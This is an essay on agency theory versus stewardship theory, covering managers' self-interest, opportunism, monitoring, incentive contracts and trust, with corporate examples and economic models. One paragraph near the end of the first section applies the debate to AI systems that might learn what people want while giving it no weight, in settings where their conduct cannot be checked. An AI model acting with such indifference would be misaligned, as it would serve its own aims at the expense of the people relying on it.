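# Stewardship theory and agency theory on whether agents default to self-interest

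## What it means to assume that agents are self-interested

Agency theory and stewardship theory are rival accounts of how people behave when they run an organization for somebody else. Agency theory grew out of economics in the 1970s. Its followers assume that a manager left alone will serve himself at the owners' expense, so they recommend monitoring, independent boards and pay that depends on results. Lex Donaldson, James Davis and F. David Schoorman set out stewardship theory between 1990 and 1997. They replied that many managers identify with their organization and want to serve it well, and that such managers need trust and room to act. The dispute began over boards and chief executives, but the claims about motive apply wherever one person acts for another.

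In March 2015 the drug company AbbVie agreed to buy a smaller firm, Pharmacyclics, for $21 billion. AbbVie's chief executive had a $1.8 million bonus that depended partly on revenue, and the company narrowly reached the revenue target only because Pharmacyclics's sales counted towards it. AbbVie's share price fell by about 4% on the announcement. Bakke, Kronlund and colleagues (2025) offer this story as an anecdote in *Growth-promoting Bonuses and Mergers and Acquisitions*. The fall in share price reflected investors' view of the deal, but outsiders cannot tell from these facts whether the chief executive wanted the bonus or simply believed that Pharmacyclics was worth the price.

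They found the same pattern in a wider study of about 5,000 acquisitions by large US companies between 2007 and 2017. In a given year 21% of companies made at least one acquisition, and the chance was 4.4 percentage points higher where all the top executives had bonuses for increasing the company's size. On average, the buyer's share price fell by 0.21% in response to an acquisition when its executives had such bonuses and rose by 0.64% when they did not. The executives still gained, because an acquisition added $212,000 on average to an executive's bonus and took about $18,000 off the value of their own shares and options. Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, had similarly found that when a merger left the buyer's shareholders worse off, the buyer's chief executive was better off three quarters of the time.

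### Owners, managers and what owners cannot see

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or body, called the principal. AbbVie's shareholders, for example, are the principal, and its chief executive is their agent. Economists use the word whatever the agent's motive, so someone who selflessly manages a charity's endowment is also an agent. Stewardship theorists often use "agent" more narrowly, for a manager who puts his own gain above the organization's. "Self-serving agent" is a clearer name for such a manager.

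In *Agency Theory*, a review of the field for management scholars, Eisenhardt (1989) writes that the agency problem arises when the goals of principal and agent conflict and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing. Both conditions are necessary, because owners who could see everything would pay for the conduct they wanted, and an agent who shared their goals would act as they wished even when unobserved.

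The principal may be unable to verify an action or a piece of information. Eisenhardt's example of hidden action, which economists call moral hazard, is a scientist who works on a private project on company time, which management doesn't notice because the research is too complex. Her example of hidden information, or adverse selection, is a scientist who claims expertise that the employer cannot judge. An acquisition is public, so the hidden action is the chief executive's search for a target, including how many others he considered and how carefully. Bakke and colleagues trace the poor returns mainly to weak synergies (the extra value that comes from combining two firms) and find little sign of overpayment once they allow for other differences between deals. That would fit a careless search. The hidden information is whatever the chief executive knows about the target's prospects and his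 own reasons for wanting it.

He can act on those reasons because shareholders own the company but do not run it. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means (1932) made this separation of ownership from control famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The book's counts came from Means (1931), *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which classified the 200 largest US railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who really chose the board. Means estimated that management chose the board in 44% of them, and that those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. He admitted that many of the classifications were "careful guesses". The Pennsylvania Railroad was a clear case of management control, since its largest shareholder, an employees' savings association, held 0.34% of the stock and no director held as much as 0.1%. Small shareholders could ignore the election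 or sign their votes over to a committee that the management had picked, so managers could in effect choose their own successors.

Berle and Means used an example to show why this matters. Suppose the people in control sell property to their own company and make $1 million at its expense. If they own 60% of the shares, they lose $600,000 as shareholders and keep $400,000. In general, someone who owns a fraction *s* of a company and takes an amount *G* from it keeps (1 − *s*)*G*, so a director with 0.1% of the shares would keep $999,000. The executives with size bonuses face a similar calculation, weighing $18,000 against $212,000.

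Berle and Means, however, concluded that the interests of owners and controllers are largely opposed if the controllers mainly want money, and they declined to say how often that is so. This condition is easy to forget, much as corporate lawyers, according to Tsuk (2005), remember the book for the separation of ownership from control but have forgotten its warning about corporate power. *On the Origins* (2019) also objects that Berle and Means wrote as though shareholders knew at least as much about running the business as their managers. Owners hire managers largely because managers know more, which also makes managers hard to check.

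### Divergence, self-interest, opportunism and indifference

Goal divergence is any difference between what the agent wants and what the principal wants, whether or not the agent's goals are selfish. Berle and Means give the example of managers who, out of professional pride rather than greed, improve quality or working conditions more than is profitable for shareholders. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, adds the example of an employee who departs from an instruction because he finds it racist or thinks it will hurt the company.

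Self-interest is the pursuit of one's own gain, whether in money, standing or an easy life. Berle and Means point out that a self-interested manager who craves a reputation for success will serve the owners well wherever people measure success by profits. A self-interested person can also be honest. David Kreps's textbook chapter *Transaction cost economics and the firm* describes a person who keeps every promise and is truthful about what she knows, yet otherwise does as well for herself as she can. As a chief executive, she might bargain hard for a revenue bonus and then tell the board plainly that a proposed acquisition would trigger it.

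Opportunism is self-interest pursued with deceit. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose term it is, includes lying, cheating and stealing, as well as the subtler practice of keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit (*Opportunism and its Critics*, 1993). Kreps even counts refusing to answer a direct question, but concedes that this stretches the word a long way. Opportunism involves self-interest by definition, but it does not require the agent's interests to diverge from the principal's. For example, an executive with all his savings in the company's shares wants what the other shareholders want, and he may deceive a lender to get it.

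Indifference means giving the principal's aims no weight at all. Adam Smith came close to describing it when he warned, as the reference publisher EBSCO summarizes him, that managers of other people's money are unlikely to take full care of it, since they neither gain from the care nor suffer from the neglect. Pure indifference involves no competing aim. A purely indifferent executive would toss a coin to choose between two takeover targets that meant the same work and pay for him, even if one would serve the shareholders far better. He would take nothing and hide nothing. But if he had even a trivial reason of his own to prefer the worse target, he would choose it, because he gives the shareholders' interests no weight.

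### Three meanings of "default"

People who say that agents are self-interested "by default" may be describing a model, a population or a policy.

In a model, self-interest is a simplifying assumption. Eisenhardt lists it beside risk aversion and bounded rationality (people's limited power to foresee and calculate), and she treats goal conflict as an assumption that theorists may relax. Without goal conflict, there is little reason to pay for results, and the choice of contract depends on who should bear the risk. Kreps sorts branches of economics by the motives they assume. Team theory assumes that everyone pursues the social good. General equilibrium theory, which studies how all the markets in an economy fit together, assumes that people are self-interested but honest, while the economics of information assumes that they lie when lying pays. An economist can use all three without contradiction.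 The way to test such an assumption is to check whether owners write the contracts the model predicts and whether managers respond to them as predicted.

Bakke and colleagues ran a good test of whether executives make acquisitions to earn bonuses tied to company size. When the dollar falls sharply, a US exporter's foreign sales are worth more in dollars, so its executives can reach a revenue target without acquiring another company. In those years, exporters with size bonuses cut back on acquisitions, relative both to exporters without the bonuses and to non-exporters with them. A model of bonus-seeking managers predicts this, but executives who took the target as the board's statement of how much growth it wanted would also have cut back once they could reach it without acquisitions. The researchers reply that boards can hardly have intended deals that lower the share price. That is a fair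 point about boards, but the executives may still have believed that their boards wanted the growth.

Default self-interest can be read as a claim about how most people behave. Testing it requires evidence of how often people put themselves first when they could do so safely, drawn from experiments, surveys and the records of managers whom owners left alone. A scandal shows only that such behavior occurs. Critics often read Williamson as claiming that most people behave this way, but he disowns that claim. He writes that most people go about their business most of the time with little or no thought of opportunism, partly because they are well socialized.

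His own reason for assuming the worst is precaution. Owners cannot see motives, so they protect a decent majority against what he calls "a determined minority". He borrows the point from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that sanctions exist so that people who would obey anyway do not lose out to people who would not. The strength of this argument depends on how large the minority is, how much damage each member can do, how well owners can screen for them, how much the safeguards cost, and whether they harm the motives of loyal people. A survey that found nineteen out of twenty managers loyal would refute the claim about most people, but it would barely weaken the case for precaution if the twentieth could wreck the company.

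Williamson sometimes goes beyond this modest position. In a 1979 footnote that Hodgson quotes, he adds that even among the less opportunistic, "most have their price". An argument for taking precautions cannot support that claim about most people.

### Knowing what someone wants and caring about it

Hodgson's main objection to Williamson is that much of what goes wrong between principals and agents has nothing to do with bad motives. The principal forms an intention and puts it into words, and the agent interprets the words, decides what to do, and acts. Meaning can change at each of these four transitions, but opportunism can enter only where the agent decides. Hodgson gives the example of a relative, a British assistant in an American company, who showed her boss a one-page document and was told to "post it". She mailed it to the addressee, but the boss had meant her to put it on the notice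 board. Nothing in the story suggests that she wanted anything except to do as her boss asked.

Knowing a principal's aims means being able to say or predict what the principal would want. Caring about them means giving them weight for their own sake, not as a means to gaining rewards or avoiding penalties. The assistant seems to have cared without knowing. Knowing without caring matters at least as much, because skilled deceit depends on it. An executive who honours the letter of an agreement but cheats on its spirit has to know what the spirit is. So proof that an agent understands the principal perfectly doesn't settle whether the agent cares, and neither does good conduct under supervision. The most informative cases are those in which serving the principal brings no reward and neglect carries no penalty.

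Caring also comes in degrees, and even a little can change an executive's decision. For a company worth $10 billion, the averages from Bakke and colleagues imply that shareholders lose 0.21%, or $21 million, while the executive gains $194,000 after the fall in the value of his own shares. If he cared about each dollar they lost as much as one cent of his own money, he would turn the deal down. An executive who goes ahead therefore either cares less than that or does not expect the loss, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

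Writers on AI have taken up the dispute over managers for two reasons. People now delegate work to AI systems whose conduct they often cannot check, and a trained system might learn in great detail what people want without giving it any weight. Some of these writers treat this indifference as the default, which again raises the question of whether they mean a modelling assumption, a prediction about most systems or a precaution.

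## Agency theory's case for assuming self-interest

Agency theorists start from the fact that when a decision is delegated, the person who makes it no longer bears all of its costs. Jensen and Meckling (1976) based a theory of the company on this fact in *Theory of the Firm*. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen's central idea was that conflicts between people's objectives create a cost that organizations have to keep down.

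Jensen and Meckling call that cost the agency cost and divide it into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent through inspection, budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee his own good conduct. Residual loss is the value the principal loses because, despite this spending, the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. Sensible owners try to minimize the total, so they accept some residual loss wherever preventing it would cost more.

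### Who pays for a manager's perks

Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $1 million and wants a luxurious office that would cost the company $100,000 but is worth only $60,000 to him. As sole owner, he doesn't buy it, because he would bear the full cost. After he sells half of the shares, his part of the cost falls to $50,000, so he buys it. The shareholders together pay $100,000 for a benefit worth $60,000 to him, so $40,000 of value is lost, whereas the crooked property sale in Berle and Means's example only transferred money.

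The founder himself may pay for this waste. Investors who foresee the office will offer $450,000 for half of the company instead of $500,000. He then has $450,000 in cash, shares worth $450,000 and an office worth $60,000 to him, for a total of $960,000, which is $40,000 less than he started with. So he gains if he can convince the buyers in advance that he won't spend the money. Suppose an auditor who charges $10,000 could rule out the office, though not some smaller extravagances that waste $5,000. The founder would be $25,000 better off with the auditor, and the agency costs would be $10,000 of bonding and $5,000 of residual loss. Jensen and Meckling use this kind of reasoning to explain why managers voluntarily provide accounts to shareholders and hire independent auditors themselves. The reasoning holds only if buyers can guess what the founder will do. If they can't, they pay too much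 for their shares and bear part of the waste.

### Separating decisions from their oversight

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how large organizations survive when the people who run them bear so little of the financial result. They argued that these organizations split each important decision between different people. The same people usually propose a course of action and carry it out, which Fama and Jensen call decision management. Other people approve the proposal, measure the result and hand out rewards, which they call decision control. In an acquisition, for example, the chief executive finds the target and negotiates, while the board approves the price and later decides how to reward him.

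Small firms often do not separate management from control. The owner of a bakery may be the only person who knows enough to judge its decisions, and he can safely make them alone because he bears the consequences. Fama and Jensen predict that organizations will separate the two wherever decision makers do not bear the consequences, even in a small charity where letting one well-informed person decide everything would be simpler. They point to the boards of corporations, large law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits.

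Fama and Jensen are less suspicious of managers on boards than one might expect. They think inside managers should sit on the board and will usually be its most influential members because they know the most. Outside directors settle disputes among the insiders and handle matters such as executive pay, and they do this properly because they want a reputation as good judges of decisions. Fama and Jensen write that a dominant chief executive is sometimes a sign that nobody is controlling decisions, in which case the company should struggle against its competitors. They expect that more often he only appears dominant because he works well with the people who check him. Later researchers tested whether CEO duality, where the chief executive also chairs the board, harms shareholders.

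The paper's main evidence is that the arrangement is common, from which Fama and Jensen infer that it helps organizations survive. But a board that reviews proposals will catch honest mistakes as well as selfish proposals, so loyal but fallible managers would also need one. Owner-managers make mistakes too, yet they often decide alone. This somewhat supports the agency explanation, though they may decide alone simply because nobody else has the authority to stop them.

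### A model of effort and pay

Boards cannot see everything, so owners also pay for results. Economists have a standard model of the effects of such pay. The manager's effort *e* produces an average output of *e* for the owner, plus or minus some luck. Effort costs the manager *e*²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. He receives a fixed sum plus a share *b* of the output. For each unit of extra effort, he gains *b* and bears a cost of *e*, so he works up to the point where *e* = *b*. The fixed sum does not affect his effort because he receives it whatever he does.

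If the manager did not mind risk, the owner could let him keep all of the output (*b* = 1) in return for a fee that doesn't depend on results. He would choose an effort of 1, produce 1 and bear a cost of 0.5. He and the owner would share a surplus of 0.5, the most they can get.

Most people do mind risk, however, and a manager whose pay depends on output will sometimes lose money through bad luck. Write σ² for the variance of the luck and *r* for the strength of his dislike of risk. A share *b* then exposes him to a risk that he would pay *r*σ²*b*²/2 to avoid, and the owner has to compensate him for it. Since he chooses *e* = *b*, the joint surplus is

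*b* − *b*²/2 − *r*σ²*b*²/2.

As the share *b* rises, this surplus changes at a rate of 1 − *b*(1 + *r*σ²). The best share makes that rate zero, so *b* = 1/(1 + *r*σ²). The table below gives the results for *r*σ² = 1.

| Manager's share *b* | Effort | Output minus cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

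The best contract gives the manager half of the output and yields 0.25, half of what was possible. Half of the missing 0.25 is the value of work the manager doesn't do because he keeps only half of what it produces. The other half is the cost of the risk he carries. The loss arises even though nobody in the model lies or steals, because the owner can reward effort only by exposing the manager to luck.

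The model can also be used to calculate what information is worth. If the owner could observe effort perfectly, she could pay a salary only if the manager chose an effort of 1, and the two would recover the whole 0.25. Perfect monitoring is therefore worth buying at any price below 0.25. Better accounts that halved the variance would raise the best share to two thirds and the surplus to one third, so they would be worth up to about 0.08.

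The top row of the table depends entirely on the assumption about motive, since a manager who cared about the owner's output would do some work for a flat salary. Williamson also complains that economists who use the model assume that the contract covers every contingency and that courts enforce it at no cost, and that they worry too much about laziness. Drawing on the economist Oliver Hart, he points out that some managers work very hard at building an empire. It might take an enormous bonus to make such a manager give up his empire, and investors may find it cheaper to force him.

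### Opportunists whom nobody can identify in advance

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, assumes only that "some individuals are opportunistic some of the time" and that people can rarely tell in advance who is trustworthy. The case for precaution therefore holds even if most people are not selfish.

Williamson supports this with a thought experiment. Two companies planning to work together for twenty years cannot foresee everything that will happen. If both could be relied on, they could cover all of it with one general clause, in which each promises to disclose whatever is relevant, to act for their joint profit and to divide the gains in a fixed ratio. He argues that such clauses would be everywhere if people kept to them. Instead, companies write long contracts or merge. An honest company would keep to the clause, but its partner cannot know that it is honest.

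This ignorance costs honest people money. If investors cannot distinguish a founder who would never buy a luxurious office from the one in the earlier example, and assume that he will buy it, they still offer him $450,000 for half of his company. He ends up with $950,000, made up of $450,000 in cash and shares worth $500,000. That leaves him worse off than the extravagant founder, who has the office. He would gain by paying an auditor $10,000 to prove his honesty, so agency controls need not be an insult to loyal managers, and in this case the honest founder has the most reason to ask for them.

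Williamson adds that organizations that run on trust are fragile, because opportunists can join them and exploit the other members. He expects cooperatives to last only if they screen newcomers and penalize abuse. He also says that existing safeguards are part of the reason people behave well. A survey that finds few opportunists among managers at companies with strong safeguards therefore doesn't show how many there would be if the safeguards were removed and people found out.

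The argument is weaker where people have time to get to know each other. Eisenhardt suggests that in a long relationship the principal learns about the agent and can judge his behaviour more easily. A board will know a chief executive who has spent thirty years at the company, although he may have had few chances to cheat on a large scale before he reached the top. The argument also doesn't imply that everyone should be treated as a cheat. Williamson calls meeting opportunism with opportunism a "very primitive response", and prefers that both sides give each other commitments that would be costly to break. He also worries about people taking calculation to harmful extremes.

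He contrasts opportunism with honest self-interest and with obedience, under which people have no interests of their own. He describes obedience as an extreme kind of stewardship and says that robots provide it without social conditioning, though within a limited range. According to *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006), he introduced the word "opportunism" in 1975 to contrast it with "stewardship", by which he meant that people always keep their promises. Donaldson, Davis and Schoorman claim much less for their stewards, so showing that companies cannot run on unfailing promises does not answer their argument.

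### Altruists who have aims of their own

Jensen and Meckling (1994) argue in *The Nature of Man* that people care about almost everything, including honour, art, the weather and the plight of others. They reject the idea that people care only about money as firmly as the critics who often attribute it to agency theorists. But they insist that everyone will trade a little of any good thing, even honesty, for enough of something else, and that people are resourceful and will look for a way around a new restriction.

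Their main illustration is the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit that the US government imposed in 1974 to save fuel. By their calculation, a driver who slowed down from 70 saved about $2 of petrol for each extra hour on the road, which few people thought worth an hour of their time. Drivers bought two-way radios to warn each other about the police, and the number of licensed sets rose from about 800,000 in 1973 to 12.25 million by the end of 1977. An owner who imposes a new spending rule on managers should expect some similar attempts to get around it.

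Jensen (1994), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory*, concludes that agency problems would remain even if we could make everyone more altruistic. Jensen and Meckling define a perfect agent as someone who serves the principal's preferences and sets aside his own. He would be equally happy to save whales, feed the poor or make computers, depending on who employed him. Mother Teresa was an altruist but not a perfect agent, because she wanted to help the poor of Calcutta and would probably not have served an employer well if the job were saving whales.

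An agent's goals can diverge from the principal's even when the agent is not self-interested. A doctor who runs a charity's hospital may, out of pure compassion, spend everything on the patients in front of her when the donors wanted vaccinations. The donors would still need to know where the money went. But her case is very different from that of an executive who buys a company to get his bonus, and advice that suits one of them might be useless for the other.

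Jensen also came to think that he and Meckling had missed a major source of agency costs in 1976. Failures of self-control lead people to act against their own interests and those of the people who depend on them. He cites soldiers who throw away their helmets and don't bother to dig foxholes. He also cites managers who overpay for acquisitions, which he explains by their wish to avoid the pain of admitting a mistake.

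### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

Jensen writes that it is "inconceivable" for purposeful action to be anything other than a response to incentives. He counts as an incentive any difference between options that makes one look better to the person choosing. On this definition, a manager who gives up his salary to save his employees' jobs is responding to incentives, and so is one who dismisses them to earn a bonus. The definition covers misers, saints and even people who act against their own interests, so no behaviour could count against the claim. It is harmless as a definition, but it gives owners no reason to expect the second kind of manager more often than the first.

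The claim that every agent differs from his principal about something has content, because a single perfect agent would refute it. But hardly anyone believes in perfect agents, so the claim is too weak to settle the dispute with stewardship theory. Jensen supports it with cases of abuse by priests and by the officers of a large charity. These cases show that some people in positions of trust betray that trust, but not how many do.

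Jensen's use of Mother Teresa is also weak because she fails as a perfect agent only for employers whose aims are, in his words, "arbitrarily chosen". Real employers and workers choose each other, and a charity for the poor of Calcutta could have employed her with very little worry about her motives. How much an owner loses depends on how far the agent's aims differ from the owner's on the decisions that actually come up, which varies with whom the owner hires.

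Agency theory becomes testable when economists specify what managers want. If managers want income, comfort and security and dislike risk, then those who own fewer shares should spend more on perks, and those who receive a larger share of the output should work harder. An agency theorist who accepts this test must count altruistic managers as evidence against the predictions, and cannot cite altruism afterwards to explain why a prediction failed.

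Researchers in the 1980s found surprisingly little connection between executives' pay and their companies' results, although agency theorists had recommended one. Jensen attributes the shortage of performance pay to the irrational avoidance of pain. Eisenhardt attributes the weak link to good information, since a board that knows what its executives are doing has less need to pay them for results. Both explanations preserve the theory, but only Eisenhardt offers a way to test hers. She proposes measuring how well boards inform themselves, for instance by how often they meet and how many members have industry experience, and seeing whether performance pay is rarer where boards are better informed.

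### The evidence up to 1989

The sociologist Charles Perrow charged in 1986 that agency theory was "hardly subject to empirical test since it rarely tries to explain actual events". Eisenhardt replied by drawing ten testable propositions from it and reviewing the relevant studies, some of which concern conflicts between shareholders and top managers. Amihud and Lev found that companies without a major shareholder made more conglomerate mergers, which join unrelated businesses. Shareholders gain little from these mergers because they can spread their risk by buying shares in several companies, whereas a manager has only one job to lose. In a study of 105 companies that faced takeover bids between 1972 and 1977, managers who owned a lot of shares were less likely to resist.

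Both findings are consistent with self-interest, but the takeover study is stronger evidence for it. A manager who wanted to protect his employees from bankruptcy would also favour conglomerate mergers. But a loyal manager who resisted bids because they were bad for shareholders should do so however many shares he owned. The link with shareholding suggests that at least some managers were thinking about their own jobs and profit from the sale. However, managers' shareholdings were not random, so companies whose managers held many shares may have differed in other ways.

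Other studies examined how companies choose between paying for behaviour, as with a salary, and paying for results, as with a commission. In her own research on shops, Eisenhardt found that the choice depended on how far managers could specify the job in advance, how closely they could supervise it and how uncertain sales were, much as the model of effort and pay implies. Anderson found that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales force when individual results were hard to measure. In a laboratory study, Conlon and Parks similarly found that people who could monitor an agent used performance pay less.

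These are decent tests of how principals write contracts. They are weaker evidence about agents, because an owner who wrongly believed that salespeople were lazy would write the same contracts as one who was right. Eisenhardt notes that the researchers assumed, without testing it directly, that people choose the most efficient contract. *Incentives in Organizations*, a survey of the later evidence, concludes that people in fairly simple settings respond to incentives much as the theory predicts, but that economists have little idea how large the response is.

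Eisenhardt judged that the evidence supported agency theory, but she called it a partial view that "ignores a good bit of the complexity of organizations". It leaves out power and politics, which help to explain why boards pay off hostile investors, and tradition, which influenced pay in both the shops and the laboratory. She also repeated Perrow's complaint that the theory is one-sided because it neglects how employers exploit workers. A principal can be opportunistic too, for example by promising a bonus and then finding a reason not to pay it. Eisenhardt also remarked that agents do not need to be watched in firms without goal conflict, which is very close to what stewardship theorists would say a few years later.

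### Broken promises without bad intent

Alain Verbeke and Liena Kano, who study the management of multinational companies, have proposed replacing opportunism with the broader idea of bounded reliability, which holds that people often fail to keep open-ended promises and that bad intent is only one of the reasons. The head of a foreign subsidiary may sincerely promise headquarters a new product by spring, then find that she has made too many promises to keep them all. Or she may put a local emergency first and let the product slip. People may also fall back into old habits because a new commitment conflicts with how they see themselves and their work. Bounded reliability would also cover the failures of self-control that Jensen describes and many of the misunderstandings that Hodgson describes.

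In partial reply, Williamson accepted that honest people with limited foresight make costly mistakes, but argued that such mistakes cannot explain why firms exist, because companies cannot fix them by replacing a contract with a merger. That seems too strong, since Hodgson's relative who mailed the document would have got it right if her boss had been standing next to her, and people who work in the same building can correct each other more easily than people who deal through lawyers.

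Bounded reliability matters in practice because opportunism and overcommitment need different remedies. An opportunist needs monitoring or an incentive to keep promises. Someone who promises too much needs fewer commitments and an early chance to admit that she is falling behind, and the threat of a penalty may make her hide it. The idea's weakness is that it covers every broken promise, whatever the reason, so no particular case could prove it wrong. Jensen had the same problem with incentives.

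A principal can still try to find out whether an agent breaks promises out of opportunism or overcommitment. An opportunist breaks promises when he benefits from doing so, while someone who is merely overcommitted also breaks promises she would have benefited from keeping. If a manager's missed deadlines have cost him bonuses as often as they have saved him trouble, selfishness is probably not the main explanation.

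## Stewardship theory's case for expecting loyalty

In *The Ethereal Hand* (1990), Lex Donaldson attacked agency theory and Williamson's work, labeling both "organizational economics." He complained that economists had reduced managers' motives to self-interest and then described managers as shirkers and cheats, although psychologists had spent decades studying other reasons for working hard. Donaldson himself studied organizational structure. Researchers in that field ask which structure suits a company's size, technology and market, and they largely assume that managers will try to make it work.

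The strategy scholar Jay Barney replied that much of the quarrel was a conflict between two groups of academics, who disagreed less in substance than Donaldson supposed. Organizational economists need only Williamson's argument for precaution, and can use it without claiming anything about most managers.

Donaldson and Davis (1991) wrote in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* that there is "no inherent, general problem of executive motivation". In their view, the typical executive wants to do a good job and look after the company's assets. Stewardship and agency theorists could therefore both be right about the facts and still disagree about how closely to watch a new chief executive.

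### The psychology behind the claim

The psychologist Douglas McGregor had described two sets of beliefs that bosses hold about their staff. Under Theory X, people dislike work, avoid responsibility and will not try unless threatened or paid. Under Theory Y, people direct themselves towards aims they feel committed to. Donaldson and Davis classed agency theory as a version of Theory X. The label suits the model of effort and pay, in which a manager on a flat salary does nothing. It suits Fama and Jensen's account less well, since they expected inside managers to be the most influential members of the board.

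David McClelland studied the need for achievement by asking people to write stories about pictures and counting how often the characters strove to do something well. He concluded that people with a strong need for achievement like fairly difficult tasks for which they are personally responsible, and that they value profit mainly as a measure of how well they have done. Frederick Herzberg and his colleagues asked about 200 engineers and accountants in Pittsburgh to recall times when they felt especially good or bad about their jobs. The good times mostly involved achievement, recognition and the work itself, and the bad times company policy and supervisors. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni distinguished organizations whose members comply because of force, pay or shared values. Donaldson and Davis took from him the idea that a manager may do something out of duty even when he expects no benefit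 from it.

This research is good evidence that people work hard for reasons other than money, but much weaker evidence that executives want to serve shareholders. Someone with a strong need for achievement may enjoy expanding the company as much as raising returns. Herzberg's engineers may have taken the credit for their good times and blamed the company for the bad ones. Etzioni classed most businesses as organizations that rely on pay.

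Donaldson and Davis also argued that executives who expect a long career or a pension from the company will see its interests as their own, even if they hold no shares. That may well be true, but it is an argument from self-interest that any agency theorist could accept. Their better argument is that a manager who has spent many years at a company and helped shape it comes to feel that its reputation is part of his own.

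Stewardship theory assumes that executives want good results, so Donaldson and Davis attributed poor results to structures that prevent managers from acting effectively, for example by leaving it unclear who is in charge. They therefore defended CEO duality, in which the chief executive also chairs the board, because it gives the chief executive clear authority to carry out a plan. Agency theorists want a separate chair who can check the chief executive. Donaldson and Davis's own comparison of shareholder returns gave some support to CEO duality.

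Even a manager with good motives and a helpful structure can be wrong. *A Stewardship Cost Perspective on the Governance of Delegation Relationships* (Krzeminska and Zeyen, 2016) cites earlier work suggesting that loyal teams are prone to groupthink and to putting more money into failing projects. Even a company with a loyal chief executive might therefore benefit from having someone else chair the board.

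### Six conditions for stewardship

Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997) set out the theory most fully in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*. They moved from arguing that executives in general are loyal to asking which managers become stewards and in what circumstances. They named three psychological and three situational factors.

The first psychological factor is the type of motivation. Some managers work mainly for extrinsic rewards, which other people give them, such as pay and promotion. Others work mainly for intrinsic rewards, such as growth, achievement and the satisfaction of using their abilities. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson predict that intrinsically motivated managers are more likely to become stewards. Performance pay also gives an owner less influence over these managers.

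The second factor is identification. A manager who identifies with a company accepts its mission and defines himself partly as a member of it, so he takes criticism of the company as criticism of himself. He tries to fix problems, whereas a manager who does not identify with the company is more inclined to blame outside circumstances. Stewardship theory also distinguishes believing in the company's goals, as a steward does, from merely wanting to keep one's job.

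Stewardship theorists also expect stewards to rely on personal power, which comes from expertise and other people's regard. Managers in an agency relationship rely more on institutional power, which comes with the job and includes the authority to give orders, reward and punish. This seems the weakest of the three predictions, because con artists also depend on personal power.

The first situational factor is management philosophy. In a control-oriented company, some people plan and check the work while others carry it out, and senior managers respond to greater risk by adding controls. In an involvement-oriented company, the people who do the work also help to plan it, and senior managers respond to greater risk with training and more trust. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson predict that stewardship will be more common in the second kind of company. This factor matters most in practice because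 owners can change it, and if the prediction is correct, the philosophy they choose affects what their managers come to want.

The other two situational factors are cultural, and both come from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared survey answers from IBM employees in 40 countries. In a collectivist culture, people define themselves by the groups they belong to, which should favour stewardship. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept that power is unequal. A small power distance should also favour stewardship, because managers and owners can deal with each other more or less as equals.

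These two predictions often conflict. Hofstede found that collectivist countries tend to have large power distances. Venezuela, for example, scored as highly collectivist with a large power distance, and Australia as highly individualist with a fairly small one. The model assigns no weights to the factors, so a board in either country cannot use it to work out what to expect.

Researchers have rarely separated the factors. Krzeminska and Zeyen complain that most studies treat stewardship as a single whole, which leaves it unclear what they measured. An exception is *An Empirical Test of Stewardship Theory* (Davis, Frankforter and colleagues, 2007), which identified three variables that predicted stewardship among chief executives.

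The 1997 version of stewardship theory makes a much weaker claim than the 1991 version. Under the 1991 version, a board could expect loyalty from an executive it knew nothing about, whereas under the 1997 version it would need to know what he found rewarding, how strongly he identified with the company and how the company would treat him. This made the theory easier to defend but less useful to a board that has to choose its controls before it knows the executive well.

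### When principal and manager each choose

Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson treat the relationship between principal and manager as the result of two choices. The principal decides whether to control or trust the manager, and the manager decides whether to act as a self-serving agent or a steward. Personality, culture and expectations of the other party influence each choice.

| | Manager acts as a self-serving agent | Manager acts as a steward |
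|---|---|---|
| **Principal sets up an agency relationship** | Controls keep the potential losses down | The manager feels frustrated and betrayed |
| **Principal sets up a stewardship relationship** | The manager takes advantage and the principal feels betrayed | The organization performs as well as it can |

When the principal and the manager both choose an agency relationship, each knows what to expect from the other. The principal pays for monitoring and incentives, the manager expects them, and losses are limited. When both choose stewardship, the principal saves most of that cost and the manager can use his judgement. "Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management" predicts that mutual stewardship has the highest potential performance, though a loyal pair can still make a bad product.

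A principal who trusts a self-serving agent has few controls in place when the agent starts to take advantage. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson expect the principal to react angrily by tightening the controls or removing the agent. A steward who works for a suspicious principal wants responsibility and the satisfaction of doing the job well, but the principal's controls deny him both. He may withdraw his effort, leave, or start to behave like the self-serving agent the principal took him for.

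New Zealand's government may have created some frustrated stewards in the 1990s. Its Treasury, influenced by agency theory, worried that voluntary organizations would shirk, and government agencies replaced many of the organizations' grants with detailed service contracts. In *Agents or Stewards?*, Cribb (2006) surveyed managers and board members at four of these organizations. They felt that officials treated them as "poor cousins" and expected them to cheat or do poor work. Yet they had much the same broad aims as the officials, and many were raising extra money to provide more than the contracts required.

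This is their own account, so it probably flatters them. It also only partly fits the 1997 model, since they resented the controls but apparently did not work less. That is probably because they felt accountable mainly to their clients, and the officials' suspicion did not make those clients less deserving. A company executive who feels loyal to the board might react differently.

The table resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But a steward gains nothing he values by cheating a principal who trusts him. If the principal is confident of this, neither has a reason to abandon mutual trust. Mutual suspicion can be just as stable, because a principal who expects cheating will keep the controls, and a manager who expects controls may do only what they require. So the two can remain in an agency relationship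 for years even if both would prefer to trust each other, and the principal will see nothing in the manager's conduct to change her mind.

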